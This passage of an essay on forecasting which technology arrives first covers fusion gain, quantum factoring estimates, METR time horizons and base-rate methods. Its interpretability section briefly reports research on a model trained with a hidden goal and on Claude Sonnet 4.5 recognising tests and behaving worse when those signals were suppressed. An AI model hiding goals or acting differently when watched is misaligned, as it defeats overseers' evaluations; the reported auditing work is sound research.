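Energy gain is a better measure, but it doesn't show whether a power plant would produce net electricity. NIF's gain counts the energy in the laser light and ignores the electricity that the laser draws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laser turns 1% of its electricity into light and a generator turns 40% of the fusion heat back into electricity. The plant then breaks even at a gain of 1/(0.01 × 0.4) = 250. If the laser is 10% efficient, the plant breaks even at a gain of 25. A forecaster who understands fusion can therefore still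 get the threshold wrong by a factor of ten by misjudging the laser's efficiency.

A power plant also has to run for long periods, breed some of its own fuel, withstand years of radiation and sell electricity at a competitive price. Progress on these requirements can coincide with a lower triple product. The European tokamak JET's campaigns of 2021 and 2023 aimed at long pulses, in preparation for ITER, and each set a record for the fusion energy released in a single experiment. Their published triple products were only 2.2 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰, compared with the 6.1 × 10²⁰ JET reached in 1991.

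### Quantum computers and a threshold that moves

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor big numbers quickly. Such a computer could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on a 2,048-bit number being hard to factor. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The usual threshold is the number of physical qubits needed for the whole calculation.

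That number has fallen sharply. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a 2012 estimate of a billion. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, and Gidney (2025) estimated less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. The last two estimates assume the same hardware: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and a microsecond for each round of error correction.

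Gidney saved space partly by splitting the arithmetic into calculations with thousands of small prime numbers, so the computer never has to hold a full-length intermediate result. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. But the calculation now takes about five days instead of eight hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of qubits fell by about 95%, but the total amount of computing, measured as qubits multiplied by days, fell by only a third, from 6.7 million qubit-days to 4.5 million.

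In 2026 several groups reached much lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues) uses error-correcting codes that fit many logical qubits into one block, which requires connections between qubits that aren't neighbours. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues) uses single atoms that lasers can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues) uses superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

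| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Gidney | under 1 million | about 5 days | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | about a month | about 3 |
| Cain and colleagues, faster design | about 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest design | about 10,000 | about 100 years | about 365 |
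| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

The figure of 100 years comes from QuTech's *Expert commentary: What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026). A machine that takes a century to read one message is no threat to anyone, so "10,000 qubits" isn't a useful threshold for RSA-2048 unless someone also states a time limit. (The same 10,000 atoms would break a key of another common type, ECC-256, in almost three years, and 26,000 atoms would do it in about ten days.)

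The largest apparent advance, in the bottom row, depends on the assumption that one kind of error almost never happens. A qubit would have to go about 100 years between such errors, which Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge is far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit goes only an hour between these errors, they estimate that the machine needs about 45,000 qubits.

Speed matters as much as reliability. Webster and colleagues' design assumes that each round of error correction takes a microsecond. Atoms are slower, and at a millisecond per round with the same error rate, the design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Cain and colleagues assume a millisecond per round, but recent experiments took several. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) says that working out which errors have occurred takes 30 to 100 milliseconds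 with the denser codes, and argues for using several hundred thousand atoms instead.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions. It argues that half a million simple qubits may be easier to build than a much smaller number with the connections that Webster and colleagues require. If that's right, their design lowered the number of qubits needed but made the machine harder to build.

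The hardware is still far short of any useful threshold. According to Cain and colleagues, experimenters have run error-corrected calculations on up to 500 atoms, held about 6,100 atoms in place without computing on them, and made 360,000 empty optical traps. A headline could accurately use any of these numbers, but only the 500 is a count of working qubits.

When the measured quantity rises at a logarithmic rate g and the threshold falls at a rate h, the two meet after

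years = ln(threshold / current value) / (g + h).

Suppose a machine needs a million qubits, and engineers have 500 of the right kind and double that number every two years (an invented rate). If the threshold stays fixed, they need 22 years to reach it. If it keeps falling as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025, they need 9 years. If it falls another tenfold and then stops, they need 15 years.

The choice among these is hard. Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Within nine months, Webster and colleagues made that cut by changing one of them. The algorithm is also improving. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, need 15% to 46% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the best version of Gidney's circuit that uses the same number of logical qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources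 Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes how a language model helped get the number of these operations below a billion, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion.

The lowest published estimate can only go down, because a higher one doesn't replace it. A forecaster who treats today's figure as fixed will probably predict too late a date for the machine. But the estimates are for machines that haven't been built, and a real one may need more than estimated.

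### Mosca's inequality

People who protect secrets don't need an exact date for the quantum computer. They need to replace their encryption early enough, and the cryptographer Michele Mosca put this condition into an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which secrets must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a machine can break it. If

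x + y > z,

some secrets will come out too soon. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. A message sent on the last day before the replacement is finished, y years from now, still has to stay secret for x years after that.

This is a relative timeline claim with a required lead: new encryption has to arrive at least x years before the quantum computer.

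The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final plan for the replacement on 27 October 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the most sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods for exchanging secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The later date for signatures makes sense in Mosca's terms because x is zero when a forger needs the quantum computer on the day of the forgery.

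According to Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*, Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved to post-quantum cryptography by 2031 and everything by 2035, while the European Union's dates are 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for medium-risk ones. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* reports that Google is aiming for 2029.

Suppose a secret must be kept for ten years. Counting from the end of 2026, x + y is 14 years for a system that changes over by the end of 2030 and 19 for one that takes until the end of 2035. If we assume for illustration that the median wait for the quantum computer is 20 years and the hazard rate is constant, the chance that the computer takes longer than x + y to arrive is 0.62 for the first system and 0.52 for the second. The slower system therefore has nearly an even chance of losing secrets, even though its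 replacement is due 11 years before the computer's median arrival date.

The value of y is also uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST says that past replacements took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard. The first new standards came out in August 2024, so at that pace the replacement would finish between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would require a pace near the fast end of that range. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports the official dates because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress in quantum computing.

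### How much the threshold matters

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

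Suppose a forecaster sets the threshold at a work-year of 2,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the data since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019.

| Doubling time | Years to one work-year | Years to three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 196 days | 4.0 | 4.8 |

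Tripling the threshold adds about 5 months at the fastest rate and 10 at the slowest. Using the slowest rate instead of the fastest adds more than two years. The rate has the larger effect because the doubling time multiplies the whole answer, while the threshold enters the formula through a logarithm. Tripling the threshold can still add a long delay if progress is slow. For solar modules, the same factor of three amounted to 11 years.

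The current value is becoming harder to measure. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are long enough, so one or two lucky results can move the estimate a lot. METR had already corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and in early September it still had no newer measurement.

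An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the predicted date. If the true horizon of the best model was 50 hours instead of 16, a forecaster who used 16 would predict a date 1.6 doublings too late, or about five months at the fastest rate. A bigger problem is that METR can no longer tell whether the rate has changed.

The table also doesn't show what else a system can do when it reaches 2,000 hours. A system that finishes half of its year-long software projects may still be unable to run a laboratory or work with a difficult customer, so those abilities belong on the list of missing steps.

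### Multiplying the missing steps

One way to account for missing steps is to give each a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, cheaply and on a large scale.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives a 60% chance that people find the necessary algorithms by 2043. Given that, the paper puts the chance that AI learns faster than humans at 40%, that it costs less than $25 an hour to run at 16%, that cheap and capable robots exist at 60%, and that production of chips and power grows enough at 46%. The product is 1.1%. Multiplying this by the chances of avoiding five kinds of disruption leaves 0.4%: regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%),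 war (70%), pandemics (90%) and a severe depression (95%).

Critics called this an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for getting a tiny probability by dividing an event into enough stages. In 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and estimated his chances at about 2%, but Trump became the nominee. One bad result doesn't refute a method, though, and businesses routinely use the same arithmetic, with fair success, to estimate how many visitors will become customers.

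Each probability needs to take account of the steps before it. Five steps that each have a 40% chance of success will all succeed about 1% of the time if they are independent, but 40% of the time if a single cause decides them all. The critics argued that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robots are largely one trend, and that a world with such AI would also build far more chips.

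Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power already assumed success in the earlier steps, and would have been much lower without that assumption. This is the right way to do the calculation, but it's hard because a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has capable, cheap AI and good robots, and forget today's chip industry when estimating what that world would build.

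The estimate for war shows how easily this goes wrong. A 30% chance that war stops progress is plausible if most advanced chips still come from Taiwan, but much less plausible if the world has massively expanded chip production, as the preceding step requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that they may have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. They rejected a related complaint, that little time would remain for a disruption after AI had passed all the earlier steps. They replied that the disruptions would happen along the way, in a world that was otherwise on course.

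Critics also objected that the method considered only surprises that would delay AGI. One proposed adding three surprises, each with a 5% chance, that could put the world back on course for AGI by 2043. The chance of at least one happening is 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, the total is still about 3%. The critic admitted that good surprises might be less effective than bad ones, since a world that is off course may be off by decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked which alternative routes they had missed and invited others to enter their own probabilities. They did give perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, so they accepted that a shock could work in either direction.

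The number of steps a forecaster lists for each technology can bias the comparison. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of success. If the forecaster lists ten steps for A and three for B, A has an 11% chance of arriving and B has a 51% chance. A forecaster who knows A well will think of more ways for it to fail, and may favour B only because they know less about it. Describing both technologies at the same level of detail helps reduce this bias.

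The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues in general for counting routes as well as steps. A flaw in one design shows only that this design will fail, and engineers can switch to another. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways to make bomb material at once, and only one had to work. Most of the essay's examples are successes, so they can't show how often a second route rescues a project. But its logic is sound. According to the essay, a single step should count heavily when every known design depends on it or when a law of physics rules out the goal.

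The essay applies this to two ways of producing a human genome with many chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would breed several generations of cells in a laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one workable way to do that. Genome synthesis would assemble the DNA from scratch, which chemists can attempt in many ways. Embryo selection has a considerable head start, but the essay predicts that synthesis will probably come first.

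Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely each route is to work and how independent the routes are. If embryo selection's single procedure has a 50% chance of working, and synthesis has four independent routes with a 25% chance each, synthesis succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. If all four routes need the same missing enzyme, they are no longer independent, and the probability could be as low as 25%. These figures leave out embryo selection's head start.

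### A claim without an agreed measure

Some claims about which technology will arrive first concern technologies nobody knows how to measure. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a race between AI's capabilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. He hoped interpretability would mature first, so that developers could check a very powerful system for hidden problems before relying on it.

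His own dates implied that powerful AI could arrive first. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027, but even if it met that goal, it would do so at about the same time as his earliest date for powerful AI. The essay is better read as an argument for speeding up interpretability than as a forecast that it would arrive first.

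Since then, AI capabilities have risen on the available measures. METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best released model when Amodei wrote, had a 50% time horizon of one hour, and that Mythos Preview, a year later, had one of at least 16 hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Slowing one technology is another way to make its rival arrive first, and he also called for companies to coordinate how fast they advance.

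Interpretability has made progress that is harder to measure. In a test Anthropic described shortly before the essay, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and three of four teams found it. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show what interpretability can do alone.

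Later in 2025, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found internal signals linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested, and when they suppressed some of these signals, the model behaved worse in some tests. This is a useful discovery about a commercial model that its answers alone might not have revealed, but it doesn't measure how many problems the researchers missed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer models completely towards methods that help with specific safety tasks.

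These results can support either side because nobody has agreed on what would count as mature. One possible measure is the share of planted problems that a team finds by examining only the model's internals, with a limit on false alarms. The threshold might be 90% of problems that the team didn't know to look for. Even then, planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

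The test would also have to use the most capable models available at the time. The number of qubits needed to break encryption falls as researchers improve their methods, but AI progress may raise the threshold for interpretability. Tools that find 90% of the problems in a 2025 model might find far fewer in a 2027 model, so interpretability could meet its arrival criterion one year and fail it the next.

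## How often comparable efforts have succeeded

When nobody agrees on what to measure, as with interpretability, a forecaster can still count how many years people have spent trying and how often similar efforts have succeeded. These two figures are enough to estimate a hazard rate, even for something that has never happened.

The obvious method, dividing successes by attempts, always gives zero for a technology that doesn't exist yet, no matter how long people have been trying to build it.

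### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. On these assumptions, the probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

We can still divide successes by attempts when every attempt has failed, if we first add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year of research is one trial and the first n years have failed, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2).

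In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, so there had been 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

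These numbers are too high because the rule's starting estimate is too high. With no failures on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Very few ambitious projects succeed that quickly. Only recorded failures lower the estimate, so the rule never takes account of how hard such projects usually are. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

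The cause is the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a rate between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

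### A lower starting chance

Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability f, which the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable efforts. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(1/f + n).

The record still contains one imaginary success, but now it also contains 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. (With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule.) Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the chance of success within the next k years:

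k/(1/f + n + k − 1).

With f = 1/300 and n = 65, the chance of success in the next 15 years is 15/379, or about 4%. The 65 failed years have lowered the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/365. Each failed year also adds a year to the median remaining wait, which has risen from 299 years to 364.

Davidson based f on four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build. He listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, which would make f about 1/76. But all the examples were successes, so he also made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300.

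The best data were on notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The other two classes only set upper limits on f. Davidson assumed that technology had transformed work and society twice in history, which put f below 1/130. He also found that if he applied the same method to every transformative technology that scientists were pursuing in 2020, an f much above 1/100 would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs within a decade.

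He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Counted from the end of 2020, this range implies a 1.5% to 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036.

The first-trial probability, f, is easy to confuse with the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method, gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, but that was his answer for the whole period to 2036. Using 4% as f would give 14% for the next 15 years instead of 4%.

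A commenter on the guide's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the method useless, partly because research has no clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. This is a fair complaint about f's name, but a forecaster can choose f without imagining a first trial, by deciding how likely such an effort is to succeed within, say, 100 years and working backwards.

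### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although far more people were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. If a field grows at the typical rate for research, this gives the same result as counting calendar years. He estimated the typical rate at 4.3% a year, based on the growth of American research since 1930, and the rate for AI at 11%, based on the growth in published papers.

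A year of AI research then counts as about 2.6 ordinary years. The 64 failed years become 164 and the 16 years to 2036 become 41, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(300 + 164 + 40), or about 8%. The extra past failures lower the chance and the extra future trials raise it, and with f = 1/2 these effects would almost exactly cancel. With f = 1/300 the future trials have the larger effect, because even 164 failures do little to lower an estimate that started so low.

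Davidson's third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He estimated that one doubling of researcher-years is worth about five doublings of computation. He based this on an OpenAI study of an image-recognition test, in which better algorithms had cut the necessary computation 44-fold in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. The chance was 7% if the largest system of 2036 used $100 million of computation, and 13% if it used $100 billion. Some other versions gave higher results because they ignored failures from before computers could rival a human brain. His average across all versions was 15%.

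To combine the three counts, he gave each an initial weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had predicted AGI before 2020. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The 8% figure dates from 2021 and deliberately leaves out every result in AI research. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had lived in isolation since 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI didn't exist yet. He meant the figure as a starting point, to be combined with evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving. If no system meets his definition by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will give a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from the 4.2% it gave in 2020. The formula doesn't account for the enormous improvement in AI systems since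 then.

### Seventy failed years against ten

Suppose researchers have pursued technology A for 70 years and technology B for 10, and a forecaster knows nothing else about them. With f = 1/300, the chance of arrival next year is 1/370 for A and 1/310 for B. If only one of them arrives next year, the probability that it is B is 370/680, or about 0.54.

| First-trial probability f | B, if one arrives next year | B arrives first eventually |
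|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1/50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The right-hand column gives the probability of arriving first, assuming the two technologies are independent. It is closer to one half because B's advantage shrinks as both accumulate failures. After another 60 years without success for either, B would have 70 failures and A would have 130.

Sixty extra years of failure are therefore weak evidence about the order unless the forecaster had expected success early on. Someone who thought at the start that both would probably take centuries has learned little from the first 70 years. B's chance of arriving next year would be three times A's if f were 1/20, but Davidson thought anything above 1/50 was hard to justify for AGI. A modest difference in f between the technologies matters more. If f is 1/100 for A and 1/300 for B, A is more likely than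 B to arrive next year, despite its longer record of failure. If exactly one of them arrives that year, the probability that it is A is 0.65.

Past failures also raise the chance that a technology will never arrive. Suppose the forecaster initially gives each technology a 10% chance of being impossible. With f = 1/50, the failures raise this to 21% for A but only 12% for B. With f = 1/300, both stay below 13%.

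These figures assume that each technology could have arrived in any year, including the first. Davidson also considered a technology that needs several independent parts, each following the same rule. Suppose A and B each need four parts, and the chance of finishing all four within 100 years is 25%, the same as with f = 1/300. B is unlikely to have all four after only 11 years, whereas A may well be missing just one. The chance of arrival next year is 0.05% for B and 0.39% for A, so if one of them arrives then, there is an 88% chance that it is A.

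The same 70 years can thus count slightly against A or strongly in its favour, depending on whether the forecaster sees them as 70 separate attempts or as 70 years of work on the parts. Finding out how many parts already work would usually be more informative than counting years.

The starting date of the count is also open to dispute. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. With f = 1/100, starting the count then instead of in 1956 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. But ancient societies made very little technological progress each year. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance was 5%. A forecaster comparing two technologies should at least start both counts at a similar stage, such as the first funded project.

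### From invention to wide use

If arrival means wide use, the wait continues after someone gets the technology to work. For the thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, the median delay from invention to wide use was 32 years. They don't report a mean, but their figures give one of about 36.5 years, which is higher than the median partly because the car took so long.

One of the thirteen, the LED bulb, hadn't finished spreading. It made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, 24 years after its invention, so the 24 years in the data is a minimum. The newer technologies in the sample seem to have spread faster, but this may be partly because a technology invented in 1988 couldn't have shown a 40-year delay by 2016.

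A technology that gets to market quickly may still spread slowly. Compact fluorescent bulbs went on sale 5 years after their invention but took another 27 to reach wide use. The video recorder was slow to get to market but then reached wide use in 8 years.

Other estimates vary widely. Gross and colleagues cite work that puts the usual time from invention to a significant market share at 50 to 70 years, and other work that gives 80 to 130 years for whole groups of energy technologies to dominate the world market. They also cite quick changes, such as nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. They think much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of wide use. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reports that the International Energy Agency expected several early-stage technologies, including long-haul electric trucks, to need between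 18 and more than 100 years to get from a first prototype to even 1% of the market in whichever country adopts them first.

A forecaster can combine these delays with Davidson's rule. Suppose engineers have just demonstrated A, a new way of generating electricity, and people have tried for 10 years to invent B, a consumer product, without success. In the sample, the median delay was 43 years for electricity generation and 27 for consumer and other end-use products. If both technologies take the median time, B reaches wide use before A only if someone invents it within about 16 years. The chance of that is 5% with f = 1/300 and 21% with f = 1/50.

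### Which cases are comparable

Suppose A is a new kind of power plant, B is a household robot, and engineers demonstrated both this year. Judging by sector, the robot should come first, since consumer products took 27 years and electricity generation took 43. The difference makes sense because power stations last for decades, so new ones have to wait for old ones to close.

But Gross and colleagues also divide technologies by whether they replace something or create a new market. A new power plant is a replacement, because it supplies the same electricity to the same grid. A household robot arguably needs a new market, along with new rules and repair services. The median for replacements, including power plants, is 32 years, compared with 35.5 for new kinds of product, so by this measure the power plant should come first.

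One can turn each comparison into a probability by drawing a past case at random from A's class and another from B's, and seeing which took less time.

| How the forecaster classifies them | Median for A | Median for B | Chance that B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sector | 43 years | 27 years | 0.83 |
| By whether they replace something | 32 years | 35.5 years | 0.46 |
| By both | 43 years | 35.5 years | 0.63 |

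Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class a forecaster chooses. This is called the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, although people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a belief doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief.

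A traditional approach is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The bottom row of the table is the narrowest, but it compares four power technologies with four consumer products. Leaving out just the car would raise the robot's chance from 0.63 to 0.83. Another approach is to choose the classification that best predicts past cases, with a penalty for extra categories, but thirteen cases are too few to test classifications well.

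Davidson uses several classes and weights them by relevance. With equal weights on the sector and replacement classes, the robot has a 0.65 probability of coming first. The weights are subjective, but a forecaster can check how much they affect the result. Here, the power plant becomes the favourite only if the replacement class gets about 90% of the weight, so people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the order. If the two classes had given probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the order would have depended on which class got more weight.

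*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is more manageable when someone estimates many probabilities at once, because statistical methods can keep it small across the whole set, although they can't settle any single case. A forecaster who compares hundreds of pairs of technologies could use these methods to find out which classifications tend to work. Someone who cares about one pair has to argue from how the technologies spread, for example by asking whether old power stations are about to close anyway, or whether households could use the robot without new laws or repair services.

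## How past technology predictions turned out

Besides using base rates of project success, a forecaster can check how often earlier predictions came true, and how early or late the technologies arrived, and use that record to correct a new prediction. If technologies in every field took longer than predicted by the same factor, the correction would change the predicted dates but not their order. Records that separate one field from another are therefore the most useful for a claim about order.

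### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1 (remarkable) and 2 (good) were for predictions that had come true, 3 for those that might still come true, 4 for those that were wrong, and 5 for those that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

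About 45% of the predictions passed. Those the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the lowest ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

The rule is stricter than a majority vote. If seven judges give a prediction a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the prediction fails. But the low score probably isn't due to the panel alone. Andy Hines, a futurist who was puzzled by it, went through all 100 predictions himself and got a similar result.

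A score of 45% suggests that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, because they implied that each innovation on their main list had a chance above 83%. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) inferred that threshold in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* from the book's second list, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with a list of innovations they called very likely.

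Accuracy differed widely between fields. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were right, while no other field did better than 50%. These rates give some information about order even without dates. Suppose someone picks one prediction at random from computing and one from a field with a 50% record. There is a 40% chance that only the computing prediction had come true by 2000, and a 10% chance that only the other one had. In the remaining cases, either both had come true (40%) or neither had (10%), so the record doesn't show which came first. Computing therefore came first in four out of five cases where the record does show the order.

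Albright credits the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. The accuracy of older forecasts also varied by field. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, George Wise sorted a large number of them into 18 areas in 1976 and found that the share of correct ones ranged from 18% to 78%. The 18% was for housing, where only four of 22 forecasts were correct, so getting two more right by luck would have raised it to 27%.

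### Which methods did best

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested whether nine characteristics of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts made the most predictions that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

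That study covered 310 forecasts whose outcomes the analysts could verify. Carie Mullins, who worked at the same consultancy, then led a larger study for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing.

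These results suggest that a forecaster should ask experts whether A and B will ever arrive, and use trends to estimate when. A later study casts doubt on the advice about experts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy and related subjects. A prediction succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. (When a prediction gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside that range.)

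| Method | Came true on time | Came true at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 17% | 33% |

Experts come last in both columns, so here they were no better at predicting whether something would happen. However, all but one of their predictions come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. Half of the quantitative predictions come from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and population is probably easier to forecast than technology. The table may therefore reflect a few documents and their subjects more than the methods.

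Mullins estimates that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and concludes that every method did better than that. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, which scored 17%. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and finding no evidence that it was worse doesn't show that it was better. The 21% is also debatable, since it assumes that a guesser picks any of the next 36 years with equal probability and that the event can happen in any of the next 59 years.

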